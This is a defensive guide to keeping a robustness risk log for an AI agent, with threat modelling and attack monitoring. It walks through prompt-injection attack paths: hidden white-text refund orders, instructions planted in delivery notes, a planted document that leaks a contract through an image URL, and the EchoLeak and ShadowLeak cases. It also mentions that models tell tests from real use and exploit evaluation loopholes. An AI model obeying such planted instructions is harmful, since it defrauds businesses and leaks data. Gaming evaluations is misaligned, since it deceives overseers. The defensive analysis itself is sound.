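# Building a robustness risk log for an AI system

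## What a robustness risk log is and what it records

A robustness risk log is a running record of the ways an AI system may fail when someone attacks it, when it receives inputs its builders did not plan for, or when a component it relies on stops working. The team that runs the system keeps the log and uses it to decide which failures to prevent, which to accept, and who is responsible for each. Its evidence comes from threat models, monitoring of real attackers, incident reports, test results, and the findings of red teams (people or programs that search for failures by acting as attackers would).

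Other industries call such a document a risk register. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its Guide 73 of 2009, defines a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks", which is broad enough to include a simple list of concerns. A typical register gives each risk a short description, a score for likelihood, a score for impact, a planned response and the name of someone responsible. An AI system needs a more detailed record because its behavior depends on its configuration, which consists of the exact model version, its instructions, its tools and permissions, the data it draws on and the safeguards around it. A team may change any part of this configuration on any working day. Such a change can make an existing entry false, and a conventional register has no field that would show this.

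### Three ways to fail

As a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support agent, a language model that reads customers' emails and acts on them through software tools. The agent handles 200,000 emails a month. It looks up orders in the shop's database, sends replies, and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros without approval. A member of staff decides on larger refunds. A filter scans each incoming email for text that looks like instructions to the model.

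Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended when it faces attacks, unfamiliar inputs or faults. The agent could fall short on all three. For example, an attacker could send an email telling the agent to refund 180 euros, in white text on a white background so that a human reader wouldn't see it. The model then follows the instruction as though the shop had written it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works by hiding instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

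The agent can also fail without an attacker. During a postal strike, thousands of customers write in about parcels that are late but not lost. If the shop tested the agent only on emails about broken and lost goods, the agent may treat "it hasn't come" as "lost" and refund parcels that arrive a week later. This difference between the inputs used to build or test a system and those it receives in use is called distribution shift.

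A component can also fail. For example, suppose the order database slows down and returns an empty result. The agent takes this to mean that the order has not been refunded, and refunds it again.

These failures look identical in the shop's accounts, since each is a refund the shop did not owe, but they need very different repairs. The shop might need better separation between its own instructions and the text of emails, a new set of test emails, or a rule that the agent stops when the database returns no result. So the log has to record the cause of each failure as well as the loss.

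Official definitions make finer distinctions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts an ISO definition on which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that the system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. It treats resilience (withstanding adverse events, and degrading safely when necessary) and security (avoiding, resisting and recovering from attacks) as related but distinct properties. This is a poor way to divide a log, though it may suit an organisation with a separate department for each property, because one failure can involve several of them. For example, an attacker who knows about the empty-answer fault could ask for second refunds whenever the database is slow.

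### Risk, vulnerability, incident and near miss

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two ISO definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives the safety definition priority for the most capable general-purpose systems. The EU's AI Act also combines the probability of harm with its severity in its definition, which Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* reproduces. A robustness log can use the safety definition if "harm" is widened to include lost money and leaked data, because otherwise the shop's refunds would hardly count.

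In the white-text email example, the risk is that hidden instructions may lead the agent to pay out money, with some probability and at some cost. This is possible because the model does not reliably separate the shop's instructions from text that strangers send it. That weakness is the vulnerability, and it exists whether or not anyone has exploited it. An incident is an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm, such as a payment of 180 euros to a stranger. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when the agent obeys the hidden line and orders the refund, but the payment system rejects it because the customer's card has expired.

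If the shop logged only incidents, the log would stay empty until the first loss, and readers could mistake that for good news. A list of vulnerabilities wouldn't show whether a risk remains. If the shop took away the agent's power to issue refunds, the model would be as easy to trick as before, but this particular risk would be gone. If the engineers blocked white text and closed the ticket, the risk would remain wherever the same trick works in an attached PDF. Near misses are the easiest to leave out. Staff can correctly file the rejected payment under "no harm done", even though the trick fully worked on the model and the payment failed only because the card happened to have expired.

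### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides it into numbered outcomes, two of which apply directly to a risk log. Under MAP 5.1, an organisation identifies and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and other data. Under MEASURE 3.1, the organisation has the methods, staff and records it needs to identify and track known, unexpected and emerging AI risks over time, based on factors such as the system's intended performance and its actual performance once deployed.

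Neither outcome mentions a register, and NIST warns that its actions are not a checklist. The companion Playbook is more practical and suggests that organisations name the people responsible for tracking emergent risks, consider how often to re-check the system, and document a rate of occurrence and a severity level even for risks that are difficult to measure. The last suggestion is awkward, because NIST also acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. A log needs to allow "unknown" as an entry, because a number written down only to fill a box can mislead more than a blank would.

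NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. MAP 5.1 and MEASURE 3.1 contain no such references, so that instruction alone is no reason to expect them to change.

The EU's AI Act is law, though the articles that matter here cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 concerns risk management. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must set up, document and maintain a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. It has four steps:

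- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring data once the system is on the market;
- adopt measures against the risks identified.

The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Providers must also test the system before it reaches the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. A provider that decides what counts as good enough only after seeing the result of an attack test has not complied.

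Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backups or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers attacks, including tampering with training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The white-text email fits that last phrase well enough, though the article does not mention prompt injection by name. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use.

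These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July. The legislators' reasons included delays to technical standards and national oversight arrangements. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that fall under Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A dated history of changes therefore has some legal value,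 because it helps a provider show whether and when the design changed.

The shop's agent is probably outside the high-risk rules, whatever the date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields. In Statewatch's *Annex I*, the wording on essential services covers such things as eligibility for public benefits and credit scoring. Refunding a broken kettle is unlike either, but an agent that reads emails for a benefits office and revokes people's payments could fall under the rules.

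### Entries and evidence items

Neither NIST nor the EU prescribes a layout for the log. The most important choice is to keep entries separate from evidence items. An entry is a claim about what may happen, and states one risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. An evidence item is one dated observation or analysis attached to an entry, with its source and the configuration it applies to.

A team that records risks and test results together ends up with lines like "Prompt injection: tested in March, fine." That may have been a fair summary in March, but by June the system has a new model, and nobody can tell whether "fine" describes the current risk or the March test. If the team keeps separate records, the test result remains true of the March configuration, and the risk's owner has to decide whether to keep relying on it.

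Separate records also let one entry keep conflicting evidence, such as a test in which every attack failed and a near miss from the following week. An entry can also exist before anyone has taken a measurement. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to track important risks even if they cannot yet measure them, which is hard to do in a log where every line is a test result.

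Keeping two records adds clerical work, because someone has to write both and maintain the links between them. One table may be enough for a small internal tool with five known risks, but probably not for an agent that can spend money.

An evidence item needs these fields:

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Two people log the same event and the team counts it twice |
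| Date of the observation | Old results pass for current ones |
| Source and kind of evidence | A reader cannot tell a customer's complaint from a controlled test, or go back and ask |
| The observation itself | Only the verdict survives ("fine"), and nobody can judge it afresh |
| Configuration | Readers apply a result from one version of the system to another |
| Method and conditions | Nobody can repeat the work, and a weak test looks like a strong one |
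| Count and exposure | "Three unauthorised refunds" could mean three in 200,000 emails or three in 50 attempts |
| Known limits | Readers assume the test covered attachments when it did not |
| Entries it bears on | The item sits in the log and changes nothing |

Exposure here means the amount of use over which the team counts failures, such as emails handled.

The row for method and conditions has become more important lately. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose the shop's test emails all come from "Test Customer 14" and ask about an order for one blue widget. A perfect score might mean that the agent resists hidden instructions, or that the model recognised a test. A later reader can suspect the second explanation only if the item describes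 the emails.

A front page is the natural place for information that applies to the whole log. Ziosi and colleagues leave recording and reporting out of their survey, but their account of how risk management begins covers much of what the page needs: the system's intended use and its boundaries, foreseeable misuse, the models and data involved, and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The page should also state the team's assumptions and assessment methods. It should have its own dated versions, because redefining a term such as "likely" on the rating scale changes the meaning of existing ratings even when no entry is edited.

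### Entry R-07

The invented shop's log has an entry for the white-text email and its relatives. On the day the team opens it, it looks like this:

| Field | R-07 | What goes wrong without the field |
|---|---|---|
| Number and title | R-07. Instructions hidden in an incoming email make the agent issue a refund nobody authorised. | Colleagues discuss "the injection thing" and mean different risks |
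| Cause | An outsider hides instructions in an email and the model follows them | The team repairs the wrong part |
| Event | The agent issues a refund that neither the shop's rules nor its staff allow | Nobody can say whether it has happened |
| Consequence | The shop loses up to 200 euros per refund, and the attacker can send the email again | The team has no basis for judging severity |
| Scope and assumptions | Email text and attachments; the payment system enforces the 200-euro limit; anyone can write to the agent | An assumption fails and nobody knows that the rating depended on it |
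| Configuration | C-1: the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards in use on 1 June 2026 | The rating outlives the system it described |
| Safeguards | Email filter; 200-euro limit; staff approval above it | The team counts on a safeguard that someone has switched off |
| Evidence items | None yet | Nobody can check the rating |
| Rating and confidence | Not yet rated | The team cannot rank this risk against others |
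| Owner | Head of support systems | Everyone assumes a colleague is dealing with it |
| Decision and reasons | Keep automatic refunds while the team gathers evidence; staff approval for every refund considered and rejected as too slow for customers | The team repeats the argument, or forgets that it accepted the risk |
| Review | Every three months, and at every change of configuration | The entry goes stale |
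| Version history | Version 1, 1 June 2026 | Someone edits a rating and the old reasoning vanishes |

The title describes an event rather than a technique such as "prompt injection". Prompt injection could also make the agent send one customer's address to another, but that needs its own entry because the harm is different and a 200-euro limit would not contain it. The words "nobody authorised" narrow the entry further. They exclude cases where a customer gets a generous refund by appealing for sympathy and the refund is within the shop's rules, though this may still be a problem for the shop.

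The 200-euro limit caps each refund but not the total. An attacker might send one or several thousand of the 200,000 monthly emails, and nothing in C-1 as described would stop the agent from paying each time.

The row for decision and reasons follows another recommendation from Barrett and colleagues, that organisations document the options they considered and why they chose as they did. Filling in every field does not ensure that anyone acts. Toyota's risk register listed the damage to its reputation that malfunctions in the Prius could cause, but the company failed to act on that risk. If an entry has an owner and a review date, there is at least someone to ask about it.

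R-07 has no evidence items yet because the team opened it before anything had gone wrong. The team can still work out who would send such an email, what they would gain, and which parts of the system they would have to get past.

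## Threat modelling before anything has failed

Threat modelling lets the team gather evidence for R-07 before a loss occurs. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define it as "analyzing representations of a system" to find security and privacy concerns. A representation can be a whiteboard sketch, so the team can do this work before the agent answers any email. The result is a threat model, a structured account of who could attack the system, through which part, and to what effect.

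### From a diagram to a log entry

Practitioners disagree about who should do threat modelling. The UK Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling*, updated in October 2025, reserves it for cyber security specialists, with input from the team that builds the service. The Manifesto says it should be "You. Everyone." At the shop, a specialist working alone would probably miss things, because the support staff are the ones who know what customers type into the forms.

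The team begins by drawing the system, usually as a data flow diagram, which shows external entities, processes, data stores, and the flows of data between them. Customers are an external entity; the filter, agent and payment system are processes; and the order database is a data store. The diagram has to show the system as it really runs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* stresses the step where software assembles the prompt, meaning everything the model will read, because unexamined assumptions about trust accumulate there. Suppose the shop's prompt contains the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the order record, which includes a box for delivery notes such as "leave it with the neighbour".

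Next, the team marks every place where untrusted material enters the system. The email is an obvious one. The delivery note is easy to overlook because it comes from the shop's own database, but a customer wrote it, and the filter scans only emails.

The team then lists possible attackers, what each can access, and what each wants. A customer with an order may want money, while a stranger without an order may want somebody else's address. A former employee may know which phrases trigger the filter.

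An attack path is the series of steps between an attacker and a result. Suppose the payment system sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order. The attacker then has to buy something first, which costs money and puts a name on record. She orders a coffee machine for 180 euros and uses the delivery note to write an instruction to refund the order. Later she sends an ordinary email asking where her parcel is. The agent looks up the order, reads the note and issues the refund, and she keeps the coffee machine.

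The team notes any safeguard that applies to each step. The delivery note does not pass through the filter, and the 180-euro refund is under the limit. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, separates safeguards that make an attack harder from those that help only afterwards, such as logs and alerts. A weekly check of refunds might catch this customer, but only after she has the money. A path that depends on a 5,000-euro refund fails at the payment system, which enforces the limit whatever the model requests. The team can strike out that path, as long as it records the assumption that the limit works.

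Each path that survives becomes an entry. The delivery note gets its own entry, R-08, because better email scanning would not address it. The analysis is an evidence item with a date, a method and the configuration C-1. Its field for count and exposure stays empty because nobody has tried the attack. A threat model can show that a path is open, but not how often the model would follow the note or how many customers would think of writing one.

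### STRIDE, attack trees and failure mode and effects analysis

"What could go wrong?" is hard to answer from a blank page, so teams use methods that break the question into parts. STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat, named for their initials. According to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999. The team goes through the diagram and asks which of the six could affect each element.

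| Kind of threat | Example for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone writes from an address that resembles a customer's, and the agent discusses the order |
| Tampering | A customer plants instructions in a delivery note |
| Repudiation | The shop cannot show which message led to a refund, so it cannot dispute the customer's account |
| Information disclosure | The agent sends one customer's address to another |
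| Denial of service | Someone sends 100,000 long emails and real customers wait for days |
| Elevation of privilege | A person who may only write emails gets to use the agent's power to refund |

This stops the team from spending the whole afternoon on its favourite attack. But the output is a flat list. The coffee machine attack appears twice, as tampering and as elevation of privilege, and nothing in the list shows that one leads to the other.

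An attack tree shows how the steps of an attack connect. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node.

Another invented system is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching company documents and passing the relevant ones to a language model. Suppliers can upload files, which the assistant indexes automatically. It can read every document, no matter who is asking, and it displays images in its answers. An outsider wants the text of a confidential contract. The numbers, also invented, are days of the attacker's work.

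- Goal: obtain the contract text (OR): 4 days
  - Plant a document (AND, in this order): 4 days
    - Get it into the index (OR): upload it as a supplier, 1 day; steal an employee's login and save it to a shared folder, 10 days
    - Word it so that a common question brings it up: 1 day
    - Hide instructions in it that make the model find the contract and copy the text into the web address of an image: 2 days
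    - Wait for an employee's screen to load the image, which sends that address to the attacker's server: 0 days
  - Ask for the contract (AND): 11 days
    - Steal an employee's login: 10 days
    - Find a question that makes the assistant quote the contract: 1 day

Under Schneier's rules, an OR node takes as many days as its shortest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. Planting a document therefore takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 days, and so does reaching the goal.

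Now the company can try out safeguards on paper. If staff check every upload, the attacker needs a stolen login to plant the document. That takes 13 days, so asking directly becomes the quickest attack, at 11 days. If the company instead blocks images from outside addresses, the planted document no longer works as drawn, and the quickest attack again takes 11 days. Doing both gives the same result. The better repair is to let the assistant read only what the person asking may read. A stolen login then has to belong to somebody cleared for the contract, and the planted document works only when such a person asks the question. Nagaraja and Bahsi found a similar pattern in their healthcare trees, where many different threats often shared a few main paths and weak points.

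They do the arithmetic differently, though. They score how easy each step is with a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

With the standard weights, a simple attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a legitimate user scores about 3.9. If a member of staff has to approve the action, the score falls to about 2.8. An OR node takes the score of its easiest branch, and a chain of steps takes the score of its hardest. The severity of the harm is added only at the root, so that the damage from a stolen login that appears in several trees isn't counted repeatedly. One weakness of scoring a chain by its hardest step is that ten fairly hard steps score the same as one, whereas Schneier's sum would separate them. The rule should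 therefore be recorded in the log next to the score.

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the parts of a system and doesn't assume an attacker. For each part, the team lists how it could fail, how that would affect the rest of the system, and whether anyone would notice. The order database could be unreachable, slow or out of date, or it could return an empty result. The empty result is the most dangerous because it looks like a normal answer. Asking about it would reveal the risk of double refunds before the shop had paid any.

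The method suits the database better than the model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but can't easily divide a neural network into smaller parts. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change how a model fails. The shop can still treat the model as one part, list the wrong outputs that would matter, such as treating a late parcel as lost, and use tests to estimate how often they occur.

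An attack tree won't reveal such failures, since its root is an attacker's goal. STRIDE may reveal some by luck. For example, someone who asks about information disclosure may notice that the agent could send an address to the wrong customer with no attacker involved.

### Formats that cover attacks and accidents

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, December 2025) uses a single format for attacks and accidents. Its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework is for organisations that run AI agents, and the framework's central document is a risk register. Each risk in the register links an element of the system, a failure mode and at least one hazard.

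The element can be a component, such as the model or its tools, or part of the design, such as access controls. It can also be a capability, meaning something the system can do on its own, such as running code or making payments. There are three failure modes. In "agent failure" the agent performs badly without outside interference, in "external manipulation" someone tricks it, and in "tool or resource malfunction" something it relies on breaks or proves inadequate. The hazards fall into nine categories, including data breaches, illegal activities and misrepresentation. The shop's three failures from the start fit fairly well:

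| Failure | Element | Failure mode | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text triggers a refund | Capability: business transactions | External manipulation | Illegal activities (fraud) |
| Agent refunds parcels that are only late | Capability: business transactions | Agent failure | No close match |
| Empty database result leads to a second refund | Component: tools | Tool or resource malfunction | Application failure |

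None of the nine categories covers plain loss of money, so the postal strike has no close match and the shop would have to add a category. The format's main strength is that two of its three failure modes need no attacker, so a team that works through the combinations has to think about accidents as well. Some combinations make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. Applied strictly, that rule would remove any path that nobody has demonstrated yet, and finding those paths is a large part of the reason to do threat modelling.

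Microsoft's AI red team uses a format that describes a single failure in more detail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) presents the format, which the team published after more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It records the system, the actor, the tactics, techniques and procedures used, the weakness that made them possible, and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who meant no harm. Where possible, the team labels the techniques with terms from public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems.

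In their example, which is close to R-07, a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to a person whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail, and the assistant outputs a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, the technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is the same as in R-07. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

R-07 has a single field for cause, which mixes up the actor, the technique and the weakness. Splitting the field would show that a filter for white text addresses one technique but doesn't fix the weakness.

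The format came out of attacks on working systems, but a team can fill it in from a diagram. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend working backwards from the impact and considering what the model can do. A larger model may understand instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, when a smaller one cannot. Upgrading the model could therefore make possible an attack that the team had correctly ruled out.

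### Endless lists and missing threats

A common objection to threat modelling is that the list of threats never ends. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a fairly modest business system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system's diagram had 46 elements, so asking all six STRIDE questions about each would make 276 questions, and every question could produce several plausible threats. A log with 500 entries is hardly better than none, because nobody will review them.

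Khoo and colleagues address this with a threshold. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and requires safeguards only for risks that reach a minimum score on both. For a hypothetical research assistant, with minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of 38 applicable risks required safeguards. For a hypothetical coding agent at a more cautious company, with minimums of 3 for both, 25 of 48 did.

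This makes the list manageable, but the first pair of minimums would also drop a catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. Microsoft argues that impact alone should set priority, while likelihood should shape the response, partly because a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day in a global product. The shop's agent would have such a failure about once every five months, so the argument from scale is weaker for the shop, but a severe failure still deserves attention even if it is rare. A sensible compromise is to use the threshold to decide which risks to work on now, and to keep the dropped risks in a separate list with the date and the reason.

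The other objection is harder to answer. Nobody can show that a threat model is complete, because there is no full list of real threats to compare it with. Experts can write a reference list, but they miss threats too.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, found a partial solution to this problem. They took two applications with 70 deliberate flaws between them and gave two threat modelling tools the applications' diagrams and descriptions, but not the list of flaws. An expert then judged which flaws were covered by the threats each tool identified. Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 39 and missed all 10 flaws in an AI customer support feature. The researchers' own tool, built on the language model GPT-5, covered 65.

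The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favours the GPT-5 tool. Its figure combines several runs, while the figure for Microsoft's tool comes from one, and the scoring did not penalise irrelevant threats. GPT-5 may also have seen the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. The result for the AI flaws is still a good reason not to rely on a conventional STRIDE tool for a system like the shop's.

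Methods designed for AI also have gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to the email system and compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language model applications. One method missed prompt injection. None identified excessive agency, the risk that a system has more power to act than it should. Using such a method, the shop might well find the hidden text in an email but never consider whether the agent needs to issue refunds by itself. The same researchers applied all three methods, so the study doesn't show how much two separate teams' results would differ.

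Language models can't yet be relied on to find every threat. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novice and expert humans on two biometric login systems. The tools did worst on the threats that experts find. Models also often miss consequences that follow from other threats. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), they nearly always labelled eavesdropping on a 5G connection as information disclosure and missed that it could lead to tampering. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models on 5G threats and found that larger ones generally did better, but not consistently enough to rely on. Newer models may do better.

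Models can still be useful as a second check on a list of threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports that three models, given 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, also produced plausible threats that were not among the known ones.

Schneier concedes that a team can always forget an attack. He advises handing the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary. The Manifesto likewise recommends drawing the system in more than one way, since no single view is ideal. Tests by Adamov and colleagues offer some support for a second look. On the larger application, which had 63 flaws, two configurations of their tool covered 54 and 52 separately and 58 together. The shop can get a second look by giving its diagram to somebody who wasn't in the room. It should record under "known limits" who looked, which methods they used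 and which parts of the system they left out.

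## Threat monitoring of real attackers

The shop's threat model shows that a customer could hide an instruction in a delivery note, but not whether anyone has tried it. Threat monitoring means continually collecting evidence about what real attackers attempt and achieve. The team uses this evidence to keep the threat model up to date and, with luck, to learn about a method criminals have used on others before they use it on the shop.

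### Where the evidence comes from

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is a good place to start. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2020 with Microsoft and others, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The catalogue sorts attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as initial access) and techniques (how the attacker gets it), and adds case studies and countermeasures. It is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies in September 2025, and the training company EC-Council now counts 57, along with 170 techniques. New releases come out monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). The shop can check its own list of threats against the catalogue, but 57 cases worldwide can't show how often attackers use any one technique.

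A flaw in a particular product usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. Its public record often includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Attackers don't necessarily exploit severe flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that scored 9.3, a critical rating, although a separate forecasting system gave it a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days.

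The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. It includes only flaws that have a CVE number. The shop could learn from it that criminals are attacking its brand of database software, but a weakness in how the shop built its own agent will hardly ever have a CVE number, so the agent's absence from the list is no evidence that it is safe.

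AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models, and security companies publish what they find on customers' networks. Only the developer can read what the attacker typed into its model. But much of this material is about criminals who use AI to attack something else, for example by writing scam emails, whereas R-07 is about an attack on an AI system. Evidence that scammers write better emails might lead the shop to expect more attempts, but it doesn't show that the agent would obey those emails.

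Some evidence circulates privately. Companies in the same industry often exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counts about 19 ISACs and about 16 threat intelligence bodies among the organisations whose work touches on AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for the developers of the most capable models, has its own channel for sharing information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying model capabilities. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority after the event. An online shop would not qualify for the Forum, but it could join an ISAC for retailers. If a warning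 arrives in confidence, the evidence item may have to describe its source in general terms.

The shop's own logs are the most relevant source if they record what text the model read, which actions it requested and how the payment system responded. Logging in the wrong place can miss an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that let a crafted email send a user's private data to an outsider. The data left from the AI service's side, so the user's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

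### From a report to an evidence item

Most of what the team reads will have no bearing on the agent. Four questions sort out what does:

1. **Does the system have the affected part?** The part may be a product, such as one version of a database, or an arrangement, such as a model that reads strangers' messages and can spend money. A report about someone else's product can still be evidence about a shared arrangement, though weaker.
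2. **Could the attacker reach it?** Anyone can email the agent. An attack that requires tampering with the model's training data is out of reach for the shop's customers, since the shop buys its model ready-made.
3. **How good is the source?** The team should find out who saw the event first-hand and who gains from the claim. Ten news articles that rely on one company's statement count as one source.
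4. **Has somebody proposed the attack, demonstrated it, or used it against a real target?**

ATLAS has had a similar scale for the fourth question since September 2025. It marks a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The log's "proposed" is a little broader than "feasible" because it also covers ideas nobody has tried, such as the delivery note in R-08.

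The only proof that attackers have adopted a method is its use against a real target. A demonstration shows that the path works, which may be reason enough to close it, but researchers will spend months on an attack that a thief would find too much trouble. The team should also grade the particular path, because ATLAS grades whole techniques. Criminals may well have used prompt injection somewhere without using it to get a refund from an email agent.

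If the answer to the first or second question is no, the team can stop there and write one line saying why, so that no one reviews the same report again in three months.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025 that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending an employee a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions in the email, and send confidential information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

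The cause is the same as in R-07. Microsoft had tried to guard against it with a filter for hidden instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list of permitted web addresses, but the researchers found a way past each. The filter matters most to the shop because R-07 also relies on such a filter.

EchoLeak should be graded as "demonstrated" rather than "used". Researchers broke a commercial product with it, but Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone attacked customers. The flaw's record in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes CISA's assessment, "Exploitation: none". Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which a hurried reader might take to mean that attackers had used it.

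The log should say "no known use" rather than "none". CISA recorded "none" three days after the flaw became public and has not dated a newer judgement. Microsoft is best placed to search its servers for earlier attacks, but it also has the most to lose from finding one.

The record also has a dash in place of the affected version, because it covers only the Copilot service hosted on Microsoft's servers. The shop's log can therefore identify the configuration only by date, as Copilot before the fix of May 2025.

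### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group and that North Korea denies the accusation. Binance had frozen about $2.85 billion of the assets by 3 November, when it published its account.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) details that account. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September, they lured a second engineer into a fake job interview with an assignment that contained malicious code. On 20 October, they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over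 the computers of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. Nine days later, they used credentials stolen from one of those colleagues to start the theft.

People disagree about how much AI had to do with the Binance theft. On 30 October, four days before Binance published its account, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one expert's view that the theft was a sign of much more AI hacking to come. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blamed the June download, because the engineer had wanted an AI coding tool. But the engineer got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software, so the same thing could have happened to someone looking for a text editor.

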